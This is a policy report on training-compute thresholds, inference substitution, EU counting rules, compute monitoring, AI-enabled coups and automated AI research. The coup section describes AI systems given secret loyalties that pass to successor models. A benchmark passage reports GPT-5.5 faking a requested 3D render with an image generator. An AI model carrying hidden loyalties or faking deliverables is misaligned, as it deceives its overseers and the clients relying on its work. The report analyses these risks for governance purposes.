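The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, depends on training thresholds more than most. Its technical governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23, and require approval for training runs above 10^22. The agreement wouldn't work if inference could substitute for training without limit. Ruiloba Portilla's post, written during a MIRI fellowship, is the closest thing to a reply to Ord from MIRI, though it presents the author's own views.

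The post and Ord nearly agree on the exchange rate. Ord's factor of 0.7 means that replacing one order of magnitude of training takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, the same figure Ruiloba Portilla reports. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 in training compute takes three such steps, which require about 3,000 times the inference at 14-fold per step, or 16,000 times at 25-fold. Ord's figure of 10,000 lies between the two. The post and Ord disagree mainly about how many steps a model can take before more inference stops helping.

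Ruiloba Portilla finds that in every half-year of model releases, scores flattened or fell beyond some number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget. Two open models that OpenAI released on the same day give a cleaner comparison. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which ranked as easier.

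These results support a limited defense of thresholds. At any given date, a cap on training probably limits the best performance anyone can get from a model, at least with a single line of reasoning. But Ruiloba Portilla's data don't cover repeated sampling, the method best suited to tasks with checkable answers. Test scores also have to flatten as they approach 100%, even if the underlying ability keeps improving. And on most of the tests, the number of tokens at which models peaked grew over time, so a cap that holds today may allow better performance later. The post advises setting thresholds with room for gains from inference. For example, if inference can reliably substitute for a tenfold increase in training compute, a regulator that wants to keep models below the 10^25 level would have to set the cap at 10^24.

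*The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi's 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues the opposite. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP to train, well under the EU's threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. The example shows that the threshold can miss a leading model. It is weaker evidence that inference replaced training, because o1 also reasons at length and OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute. Better training methods could explain much of R1's success.

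*The Inference Gap* makes a stronger point about testing. Safety tests usually run a model with a fixed inference budget, but someone may later run it with a much bigger one, a problem the paper calls evaluation staleness. It proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget their service allows and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This works where the developer controls the servers, but anyone who downloads an open model can give it as much computing time as they can pay for. For open models, the paper accepts that a note in the documentation would have to suffice.

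### Inference inside training

In the other half of Ord's argument, companies use the extra inference to build better models. Much of modern training already consists of inference, so the boundary between the two is hard to draw.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them are the forward pass, which is the same calculation the model does when it answers a user. The other four are the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight. In pre-training on human text, a backward pass follows each forward pass, so the work is easy to distinguish from inference.

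Reinforcement learning uses inference during training. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. If the model learns once from every attempt, generation takes a quarter of the operations. If the developer keeps only the best 10 of every 100 attempts, generation takes 200 operations per parameter for every 60 used for learning, or 77% of the total. Generation's share of chip time is probably higher, since chips generate text less efficiently than they process it in bulk. Reinforcement learning can be a large part of training. Ord cites a report that xAI, now SpaceXAI, used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training.

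Models also write training data for other models. A developer can have a reasoning model produce many proofs or programs, then check them and add the best to the next model's pre-training data. According to Ord, this could restart the growth of pre-training if a shortage of good text has been slowing it.

Repeating the process could do more than that. In iterated distillation and amplification, a developer amplifies a model by giving it a lot of inference compute, then distills the result by training a model to produce equally good answers without the extra compute. The developer then repeats both steps with the improved model.

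DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by training on the results of its own search. Its network suggested moves and judged positions, and a search program called on the network thousands of times to look ahead. The system played 25,000 games against itself with the search turned on. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and who had won. The better network improved the search, which produced better games for the next round of training. After 36 hours the system was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. It leveled off after 40 days at a rating of 5,185, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. With the search turned off, the final network still rated 3,055, about as good as a human professional, because training had put much of what the search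 could do into the weights.

Most work lacks Go's exact rules and clear winner. Ord lists several ways the method could fail for language models: it might level off early, need a larger model in each round, or take too long. The October report adds that no lab had visibly made it work for language models, which "should give pause". By August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla still couldn't tell from public data whether any lab was running such a loop, but found that the conditions for it were in place. Developers are training smaller models for longer, and inference keeps getting cheaper, so the cost of having a model write training data is falling fast.

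Inference used during training weakens a training cap less than inference at deployment does, as long as the regulator counts it as training compute. Ord thinks the EU does. Secrecy is the harder problem, because a company could go through several rounds of improvement before anyone outside saw a product.

### How the European Commission counts it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed official account of what counts as training. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that a developer checking a model against the 10^25 threshold should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

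| Compute spent on | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other weight updates | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests that only diagnose | No |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |
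| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |

In the European Commission's example of the rule on discarded data, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for generating all 100 counts, because the developer couldn't have found the best 10 without the rest. By the operation counts above, the total is more than four times the compute for the weight updates alone. The Commission's examples don't mention attempts in reinforcement learning, but the general rule seems to cover them.

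The training compute counted for iterated distillation depends on how the developer does it. If the developer keeps training the same network, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, the total grows with every round. If it trains a new network each time, the compute used to train the earlier networks no longer counts, and only the inference that produced their private data is included. Two models with the same abilities and a similar history can therefore have different official totals. Developers also choose how to estimate their compute, and the guidelines allow an error of 30%.

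The guidelines partly address Ord's worry about secrecy. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, placing a model on the market can include using it internally, if the use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release, and a company could keep its best model in that category for a long time.

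### What an outside observer can see

All of this counting relies on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking reported training compute. The paper rates 20 possible mechanisms, one of which, workload classification, is meant to show whether a set of chips is training a model or doing something else.

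Without reading its customers' data, a cloud company can see how much power its chips draw, how busy their processors and memory are, and how much data moves between machines. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips working in step and exchanging updates at regular intervals. When chips serve users, their workload varies with demand through the day, and they often wait for memory and have less need to communicate across the whole cluster. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on signals like these identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

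That number measures how well the classifiers told AI training from other computing in general, which is easier than telling it from AI inference. Even if they did equally well on the harder task, most of their alarms could be false. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 19 of the 20 training jobs and 49 of the others, so fewer than three in ten of the 68 flagged jobs are training. An inspector could follow up on all 68, but a rule that automatically stopped every flagged job would mostly stop legitimate work.

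The results also come from settings where nobody was trying to mislead the classifier. Ansari found no systematic test against operators who were, and notes that accuracy falls when training is spread over several providers. Ansari considers classification ready for use with cooperative companies but says it still needs engineering work for anyone else.

Better classifiers wouldn't solve the problem of telling inference done for training from inference done for customers. When chips generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, they do much the same work as when they generate answers for customers, and the power and network readings can look the same. The work is part of training if the text is later used to update a model's weights. To know whether it was, an observer needs access to the developer's records or a trustworthy way to show whether any weights changed.

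Ansari describes designs for a secure processor that could help. It would sit beside an AI chip and keep a verifiable record of the chip's work, including proof that it did *not* perform certain operations, but no such product exists. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode that can verify what software it runs, but at the time of the April paper this didn't extend to jobs on many chips at once. Simple counters for the number of operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, and they would give only a total, without showing what the work was for. On-site inspection is available now, but it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous. Ansari's September paper examines tools for monitoring and controlling inference itself and finds none adequate against a technically strong government running its own models.

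### Three borderline cases

Training is better defined as any computation whose purpose is to change a model's weights than as the computation that sets them before anyone uses the model. The second definition works well for a model with one training run and one release date, but less well for a model that keeps learning. If a company updates its model every night using the day's conversations, the updates change the weights, so they ought to count as training even though the model is already in use. The European Commission takes roughly this view, since it treats a model as the same model throughout its life and includes development after release.

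The conversations are harder to classify. They produced the training data and they are private, so a literal reading of the rule on synthetic data would count the compute used to generate them. The 870,000-chip fleet performs about 1.5×10^25 FLOP a day, so any model that learned from all of its conversations would pass the EU's threshold in 16 hours. The Commission can hardly have intended that, but its examples don't cover data that is a by-product of serving customers. Counting only the inference that the company ran to get the data would make more sense. A licensee that updates the model normally takes on the developer's duties only when its changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

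A fleet that generates training data overnight is a clearer case. Suppose the same 870,000 chips serve customers for 16 hours a day and spend the other eight generating problems and solutions for the next model. They perform about 5×10^24 FLOP a night without changing any weights. The chips are running inference, but the Commission's rule counts this work as part of training the next model. That model's total would pass 10^25 FLOP after two nights and 10^26 after 20, before its own training had begun. The rule's answer is more sensible because the purpose of the work is to set weights. But the company may not decide until months later which data to use or whether to publish it, and published data wouldn't count. A regulator watching the chips that night therefore couldn't know whether the work counted as training, and the company might not know either.

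The third case is an agent that works on one project for a month without any change to its weights. It may get much further than the same model could in a single answer, and it can learn in a sense, by keeping notes and reading them later. All of this work is still inference. Caparelli Piochi warns that the total inference of agents can far exceed the compute that trained their model. That is true of a whole fleet but very unlikely for one agent. If the agent processes 100 million tokens at 3×10^11 FLOP each, it uses 3×10^19 FLOP, about 300,000 times less than the EU's threshold. A limit designed for training runs wouldn't apply to it, or to a million others like it working on separate projects.

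The answer could change if the agent's project is AI research. The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory experiments that lead to a better training method. If agents run the experiments, draw the conclusions and write the new training code, the lessons aren't learned by humans. Read literally, the exclusion wouldn't apply, and the general rule would count the agents' compute toward the next model. The guidelines date from July 2025, and the Commission probably didn't have automated researchers in mind when it wrote that phrase.

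## When a large AI workforce gives power to whoever directs it

A large inference fleet gives its director power only if AI workers can replace people whose cooperation the director would otherwise need. Power here means being able to get something done when other people object.

The argument has three premises. AI can do much of the work that armies, governments and companies need. All the copies of a model follow the instructions of whoever directs them. Until now, anyone who wanted power has needed many people to work for them, some of whom could refuse. If all three premises are true, someone who directs a large enough number of copies can do without much of that human cooperation. If they are only partly true, the director gains some power but still depends on many people.

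### People who can refuse

The premise about cooperation has the most historical support. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and a working population. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably kept it from getting much worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who coauthored the 2025 report, says that soldiers who had taken power in Ghana met so much discontent across the country that they eventually handed it back to a more democratic government.

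A small group can seize power. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups by what soldiers expect of each other. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own army, so they side with whoever looks likely to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them, which becomes more credible when nobody contradicts it. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army can be enough if the rest do nothing, and that a tenth of a country's military AI systems could be enough for the same reason. Millions of extra AI workers add little at this stage.

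Governing takes far more people than seizing power, so a large AI workforce could matter most at this stage. The soldiers in Ghana needed the rest of society to keep the country running. Davidson suggests that a regime with sufficiently powerful AI could replace people who refused to cooperate, so a general strike might no longer bring it down.

A milder version of this applies to companies acting within the law. In a footnote, Forethought observes that the need for a large staff limits what any one company leader can do. Engineers at AI companies have a lot of bargaining power, as their salaries show. A chief executive who needs 5,000 of them has to keep most of them reasonably content, but would be much less constrained if the company needed only 50.

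Staff refusal to cooperate is an unreliable check on power even without AI. In Venezuela and Hungary, which Davidson also mentions, elected leaders used human staff to remove many of the limits on their own power. AI labor could make this easier, but many people were already willing to help.

### Loyalty and access

Forethought's 2025 report considers AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, which was far beyond what AI could do at the time. It describes three risk factors for a coup.

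*Singular loyalty* means that an institution's AI workers openly obey one leader or a small group. For example, a head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, without anyone settling what the robots should do if an order is illegal.

AI systems with a *secret loyalty* appear to serve an institution but work for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that developed them. The executive could have obedient AI researchers build this loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors, until secretly loyal copies were working in the government and the army.

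*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use AI that is much better than anyone else's. A company might keep its best model to itself, or an executive might demand a version without the usual restrictions or monitoring.

The three differ in how much they depend on the size of a fleet and on having better models than everyone else.

| Risk factor | Does it need many copies? | Does it need a lead in capability? |
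|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Yes, enough to do the jobs of the people they replace | No |
| Secret loyalty | Only once the systems are in use | Yes, over the people who inspect them |
| Exclusive access | No, but more copies make it more useful | Yes |

Davidson argues that singular loyalty could be enough by itself. A president who gets loyal robots into the army doesn't need a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is obvious. Rivals may have equally good AI, but they can't install it on robots the government controls.

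Secret loyalty is technically harder than the loyalty a president could demand openly, because a company would have to hide it from its own employees, from customers and from tests that nobody has invented yet. Davidson imagines someone running a new test on stored weights five years later and discovering what the company did.

Exclusive access means having a lead, but a large fleet makes that lead more valuable. The report's most extreme case is one person with millions of superhuman AI systems. Having more chips can also create part of the lead, because a firm can then give each copy of its AI more computing time.

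A training cap could therefore reduce the risks from exclusive access and secret loyalty by keeping the best models closer in capability. It does much less about singular loyalty, because once models below the cap can do an institution's work, a leader needs only enough chips to run them and the authority to install them.

The assumption that copies follow instructions also holds better for some directors than for others. In a human staff of a thousand, a few people may refuse an order or go to the press. A thousand copies of one model have the same training. If that training makes the model refuse an unlawful order, nearly all of them will probably refuse, and otherwise nearly all will probably comply. So whoever decides how the model behaves also decides whether the copies act as a check on unlawful orders. A customer usually has to accept the developer's choice, but the developer can retrain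 the model or run a version with fewer restrictions.

Forethought recommends that developers add rules against assisting coups to the documents that set out how their models should behave, and have several independent groups test whether the models comply. It recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. This last measure limits how much AI labor one person can command, but only in the armed forces.

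### What AI workers can do now

Software provides the clearest examples of one person directing a great deal of AI labor. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used programming tool, from about 535,000 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex newsletter, November 2026), one engineer did most of this with a team's support and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. If that team had ten people, the AI cost about $6,000 to $12,000 per person-year of work.

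Rewriting a program suits AI unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and the engineer can test one against the other. Most work lacks such a clear standard.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers a wider range of digital work, including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. It has 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, half of which took more than 11.5 hours. Reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

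The best automation rate was 2.5% when the index came out in late 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In the newest results, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

A director can't dismiss everyone who used to do this work, because someone has to tell the good results from the bad. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. The 3D model was crude, and GPT-5.5 faked the picture with an image generator. A reviewer could catch this only by opening the 3D file.

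Failures also make AI labor more expensive than it looks. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of model use per project. If every project had used the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with the $633 that freelancers charged on average. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would come to about $360 per accepted project. Neither estimate includes paying people to check the work.

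The index leaves out projects that involve physical labor, direct contact with clients or results that take a long time to judge. Running a government or an army would require a lot of all three kinds of work. The index's projects also come with a clear brief and the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, therefore don't think high scores would show that AI can take over whole digital professions, though they expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness.

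Epoch AI's test of models on its own work comes closer to a real job, since the models have to find out for themselves much of what they need to know. Its 11 tasks range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) found that the best models met about 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported a score of about 82% for Claude Fable 5.2, and two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. But no model met the standard for employees. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

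So the premise about AI's abilities is true of a lot of software work and a fast-growing share of freelance projects, but not yet of whole organizations. AI lets a director today get much more done with a small skilled staff, but the director still needs that staff. The 18 million AI workers estimated earlier for a fleet of 870,000 chips cannot replace 18 million employees.

### Selling labor and commanding it

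Suppose this fleet of 870,000 chips serves a million paying customers. Each customer gets 18 AI workers on average and decides what they do. Some customers use them to write software, and others to prepare court cases against each other. The fleet's owner earns a lot of money and influences the work through its prices and its rules on acceptable use, but the customers set the goals.

If the owner cuts off its customers and puts all 18 million AI workers on its own project, one director sets the goals for work that a million customers used to direct. A training cap would miss this change, because the chips, the weights and the number of operations per day stay the same.

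An owner who takes AI workers back from customers to use on one project gains less than the customers lose in total. A hospital's AI workers are useful partly because the hospital gives them its records and has doctors who can act on what they find. Once taken back, the workers no longer have the customers' data, permissions and legal authority. The owner also needs a project with enough useful work for 18 million workers. Few projects have that much, though AI research might.

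Several things would slow the switch, most immediately the lost revenue. If each customer pays $20,000 a year, the owner gives up $20 billion a year, or about $5 billion for a three-month project, and still has to pay for the chips. A very rich company could afford this for a few months, but it would need a strong reason to expect the project to be worth the loss.

Contracts probably do less to slow a model's owner that takes AI workers away from customers. The customers could sue, but a court might take months to decide and would often award money rather than return their AI workers. A cloud company that runs the chips could be a bigger obstacle, since the model's owner may not have operational control over the chips.

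Staff could matter more, because engineers would have to redirect the chips, and some might refuse, delay or tell journalists. This protection weakens as AI takes over their work. Forethought also points out that senior people at AI companies influence how their company divides its compute and may be able to direct more of it to their own projects.

The law barely addresses the switch itself. The state reporting duties on internal use described earlier could miss lawful work on the owner's own project, and limiting internal use directly would take a different kind of law. Governments can, however, act quickly when they want to. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that earlier Fable and Mythos models went offline because of government directives, and Anthropic's product page still lists the apology to customers and the later notice that access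 to Fable 5 was back. But an order to withdraw a model from customers doesn't by itself stop the owner from running it, and could even free up chips for the owner's use.

A sudden switch is also the easiest kind to notice, because a million customers would complain the same day. The owner could instead take workers back gradually. Taking back a tenth of the fleet would give it 1.8 million workers, and customers might notice only slower service or higher prices. If the fleet grew 3.4-fold in a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the world's inference capacity, the owner could leave customers their 18 million workers and keep the other 43 million, or 70% of the fleet, for itself.

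Companies already direct AI labor on a smaller scale. OpenAI probably used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that its internal spending on AI coding is rising rapidly. For now, its human researchers and engineers direct much of this work, so the company's leaders still depend on them.

### Bottlenecks, rivals and the remaining staff

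An AI workforce on servers can't arrest anyone, guard a building or pass a law, which seriously limits the power a company can get from it. Davidson points out that AI outside a government can analyze and recommend but has no legal authority to act within the political system. A developer with 18 million AI workers could draft every law in the country, but it would still need a legislature to pass them.

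Companies can get around part of this by hiring people or buying machines. Cheap robots would help further. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production. But the robots would have to improve a lot before they could replace people at all physical tasks.

Arms manufacturers make the means of seizing power, but Davidson told AXRP that he didn't know of any that had staged a coup. One reason is that their weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the law. Another is that a country buys from many suppliers, who would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI developer could end up designing weapons for all the suppliers. Even then, Davidson doubts that the developer could easily control the resulting army. It would probably contain hundreds of different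 AI systems, and the military would check them for interference by the developer.

The legal bottleneck restrains a head of state much less, because a head of state already has formal authority over soldiers and officials. Governments can buy AI labor even though they don't own the largest fleets. Forethought notes that contracts often prevent the developer from keeping any record of what governments do with it. A large AI workforce may therefore give more power to someone who already runs an institution than to an outsider who wants to take it over.

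Rival fleets are another limit. If one company used its fleet to hack or outmaneuver the others, they could respond with their own. The five leading developers' stocks of compute are probably within a factor of three of each other, and their models are close in quality. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, which were also tied.

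This is good evidence against exclusive access today, at least among released models, but that may change. Forethought expects fewer leading developers as costs rise, or if a government merges their projects. A company that automates its own research could also pull ahead. Rival companies also offer little protection against singular loyalty. If AI workers loyal to a president staff a ministry, another company's AI workers can't take their place.

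Customers who can move to a competitor restrain a company that sells AI labor, because they can leave if it raises prices or breaks promises. They have much less influence over an owner that has decided to direct its AI workforce itself instead of selling the labor, since it has already given up their money. Each customer who leaves also frees some chips for the owner to use, though the owner then has to pay for them some other way.

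The objection that many tasks still need people is harder to assess. Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work in a ministry of 10,000 people and the minister keeps 1,000. Each of them matters more, and a few specialists who refuse an order might halt the whole ministry. But the minister can choose which 1,000 to keep and pay them more, and it is much easier to find 1,000 loyal people than 10,000. Whether the staff become more or less able to check the minister's power probably depends on how hard they are to replace. If most of them do work that many others could learn, partial automation would already give the minister a good deal more power.

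### Who could use Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. According to the essay *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser and one that was more than 25 years old. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a small number of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software whose partners included Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase.

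Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It said that fixing the world's software might take years, while AI could improve substantially within months. The essay accepts this reasoning and calls the program a useful precedent, but objects that one private company decided, without any agreed rules, which organizations were important enough to protect and trustworthy enough to have the model. It warns that people planning a coup might try to pressure or infiltrate a company in that position.

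A reader who replied to the essay thought that keeping the model private grew more dangerous over time, because a secret way into a computer system is more valuable when fewer people know about it. For comparison, the reader cited Google's security researchers, who usually give a software maker 90 days before they publish a flaw. The reader also asked what would stop a partner, or someone at Anthropic, from keeping a flaw secret and selling it.

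The restriction gave a few organizations an advantage, but nobody had exclusive access in Forethought's sense. The partners were independent of each other, and one of them, Google, is a main competitor of Anthropic. The advantage was also temporary. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. By October, according to Mantell and Stewart, the best open model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. A lead of half a year is useful for repairing software, but it would also give a small group time to do a lot of damage.

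Anthropic has since made this kind of selective access permanent. In June it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and reserved Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners, although both have the same base model, as The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the current version of Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable, which passes many questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Anthropic's reason is that people could otherwise use the model for major cyberattacks or to build biological weapons.

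A training cap would treat Fable and Mythos alike because they share the same underlying model. Anthropic decides who can use the model's full abilities, and governments have begun to claim some of this kind of access. According to Forethought, a recent executive order lets parts of the US government use the most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

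## Automated researchers and the lead they can give

AI research differs from other work an owner could give its AI workers because good results can enlarge or improve the workforce. Suppose a developer runs copies of its model as researchers, and they find a way to halve the computation needed for each token without making the answers worse. The same chips can then run twice as many researchers, who look for the next improvement. The copies might instead find a better way to train models, so that the next model does better research on the same chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both getting more research out of each unit of compute and leaving fewer tasks that only people can do.

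An intelligence explosion happens when this loop is strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on software because a developer can use a better model almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

A training cap limits the number of operations in each run but not how well a developer uses them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, or as much as tenfold when improvements at every stage of development are counted. At the threefold rate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP a year from now will match one trained with 3×10^25 FLOP using today's methods. A developer whose research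 goes twice as fast gets a ninefold gain in the same year. Its models then perform as if they had three times the training compute of a rival's that improved at the threefold rate, even though both developers stay under the cap. After a second year, the difference is ninefold.

This lead lasts only if the developer keeps its discoveries to itself. Discoveries spread through papers, departing employees and rivals who train on a model's output. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. But a delay of a given length gives a bigger advantage when progress is faster. Once progress runs at ten times today's pace, a follower that is still six months behind the leader trails by as much progress as now takes five years.

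### Diminishing returns to more researchers

A hundred times as many researchers would probably make less than a hundred times as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work and some problems have steps that must be done in order. Economists often treat the output of N parallel researchers as proportional to N^λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers raises output tenfold (100^0.5 = 10).

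Chan and colleagues estimate that if models matched top researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million such researchers. Leading developers now employ thousands of people. Going from 2,000 researchers to 2 million would speed up research about 32-fold at λ = 0.5.

For the same reason, a larger fleet gives a less than proportional advantage. At λ = 0.5, a threefold advantage in chips, roughly the widest gap among the five leading developers, makes research about 1.7 times as fast, so the larger developer does in one year what would take the smaller one nearly a year and nine months. A firm with a million chips would do research ten times as fast as a firm with 10,000.

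Running copies faster avoids this penalty, because a faster researcher also finishes steps that must be done in order sooner. In Dean's example of 1,000 inference chips, the operator can run 440,000 copies, or 1,000 copies that are each 30 times as fast. At λ = 0.5, the 1,000 fast copies make about 1.4 times as much progress as the 440,000 slower ones, even though they write far fewer tokens. Dean expects developers to shift somewhat toward speed in 2028 as the returns to more copies diminish.

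Progress also slows as the easy ideas run out. Chan and colleagues combine this with the feedback loop in one equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, E is the effective number of researchers, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software supports more or better researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

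With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, each doubling of software quality takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, so the developer gets a burst of progress that gradually fades. Historical data suggest that progress would speed up instead. Ho and Whitfill's estimates, averaged over three subfields of AI, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes only 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace in about a year and a half, provided nothing else slows it.

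That value of λ is hard to believe for researchers working in parallel, since it implies that 100 times as many researchers would do about 630 times as much work. A likely explanation is that compute grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimates attribute to researchers gains that came from compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make r look too high. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r also includes values below 1.

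### When experiments become the bottleneck

Researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models and comparing them, and this also takes chips. Suppose a useful experiment occupies 1,000 chips for a day and the developer has 100,000 chips for experiments. The developer can then run 100 experiments a day, whether it has 200 researchers or two million. Beyond some point, extra researchers help only if they choose better experiments, make them smaller or learn more from each one.

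The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, output approaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers the developer adds. The table shows the effect of a hundredfold increase in research labor when experiment compute stays fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight. The table leaves out the separate penalty for working in parallel.

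| σ | Gain from 100 times as much research labor |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2.58 | 35-fold |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek using data from 2014 to 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If developers responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

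They then measured the number of experiments near the scale of the developer's largest models instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Depending on the measure, then, the same data imply that a hundredfold increase in labor would either speed up research enormously or have no effect.

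The data are too weak to decide between these results. The dataset has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two sources may draw the line between research and training in different places.

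Forethought has been the main source of arguments that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Daniel Eth wrote the 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and also coauthored Chan and colleagues' later paper. Chan and colleagues accept that limited data suggest there would be no software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they find mixed evidence on whether such growth is necessary.

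Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones. Better AI researchers might improve those predictions, make experiments cheaper or find ideas that need no experiment at all. But some methods show their value only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute, so researchers running a small experiment could have missed most of its value.

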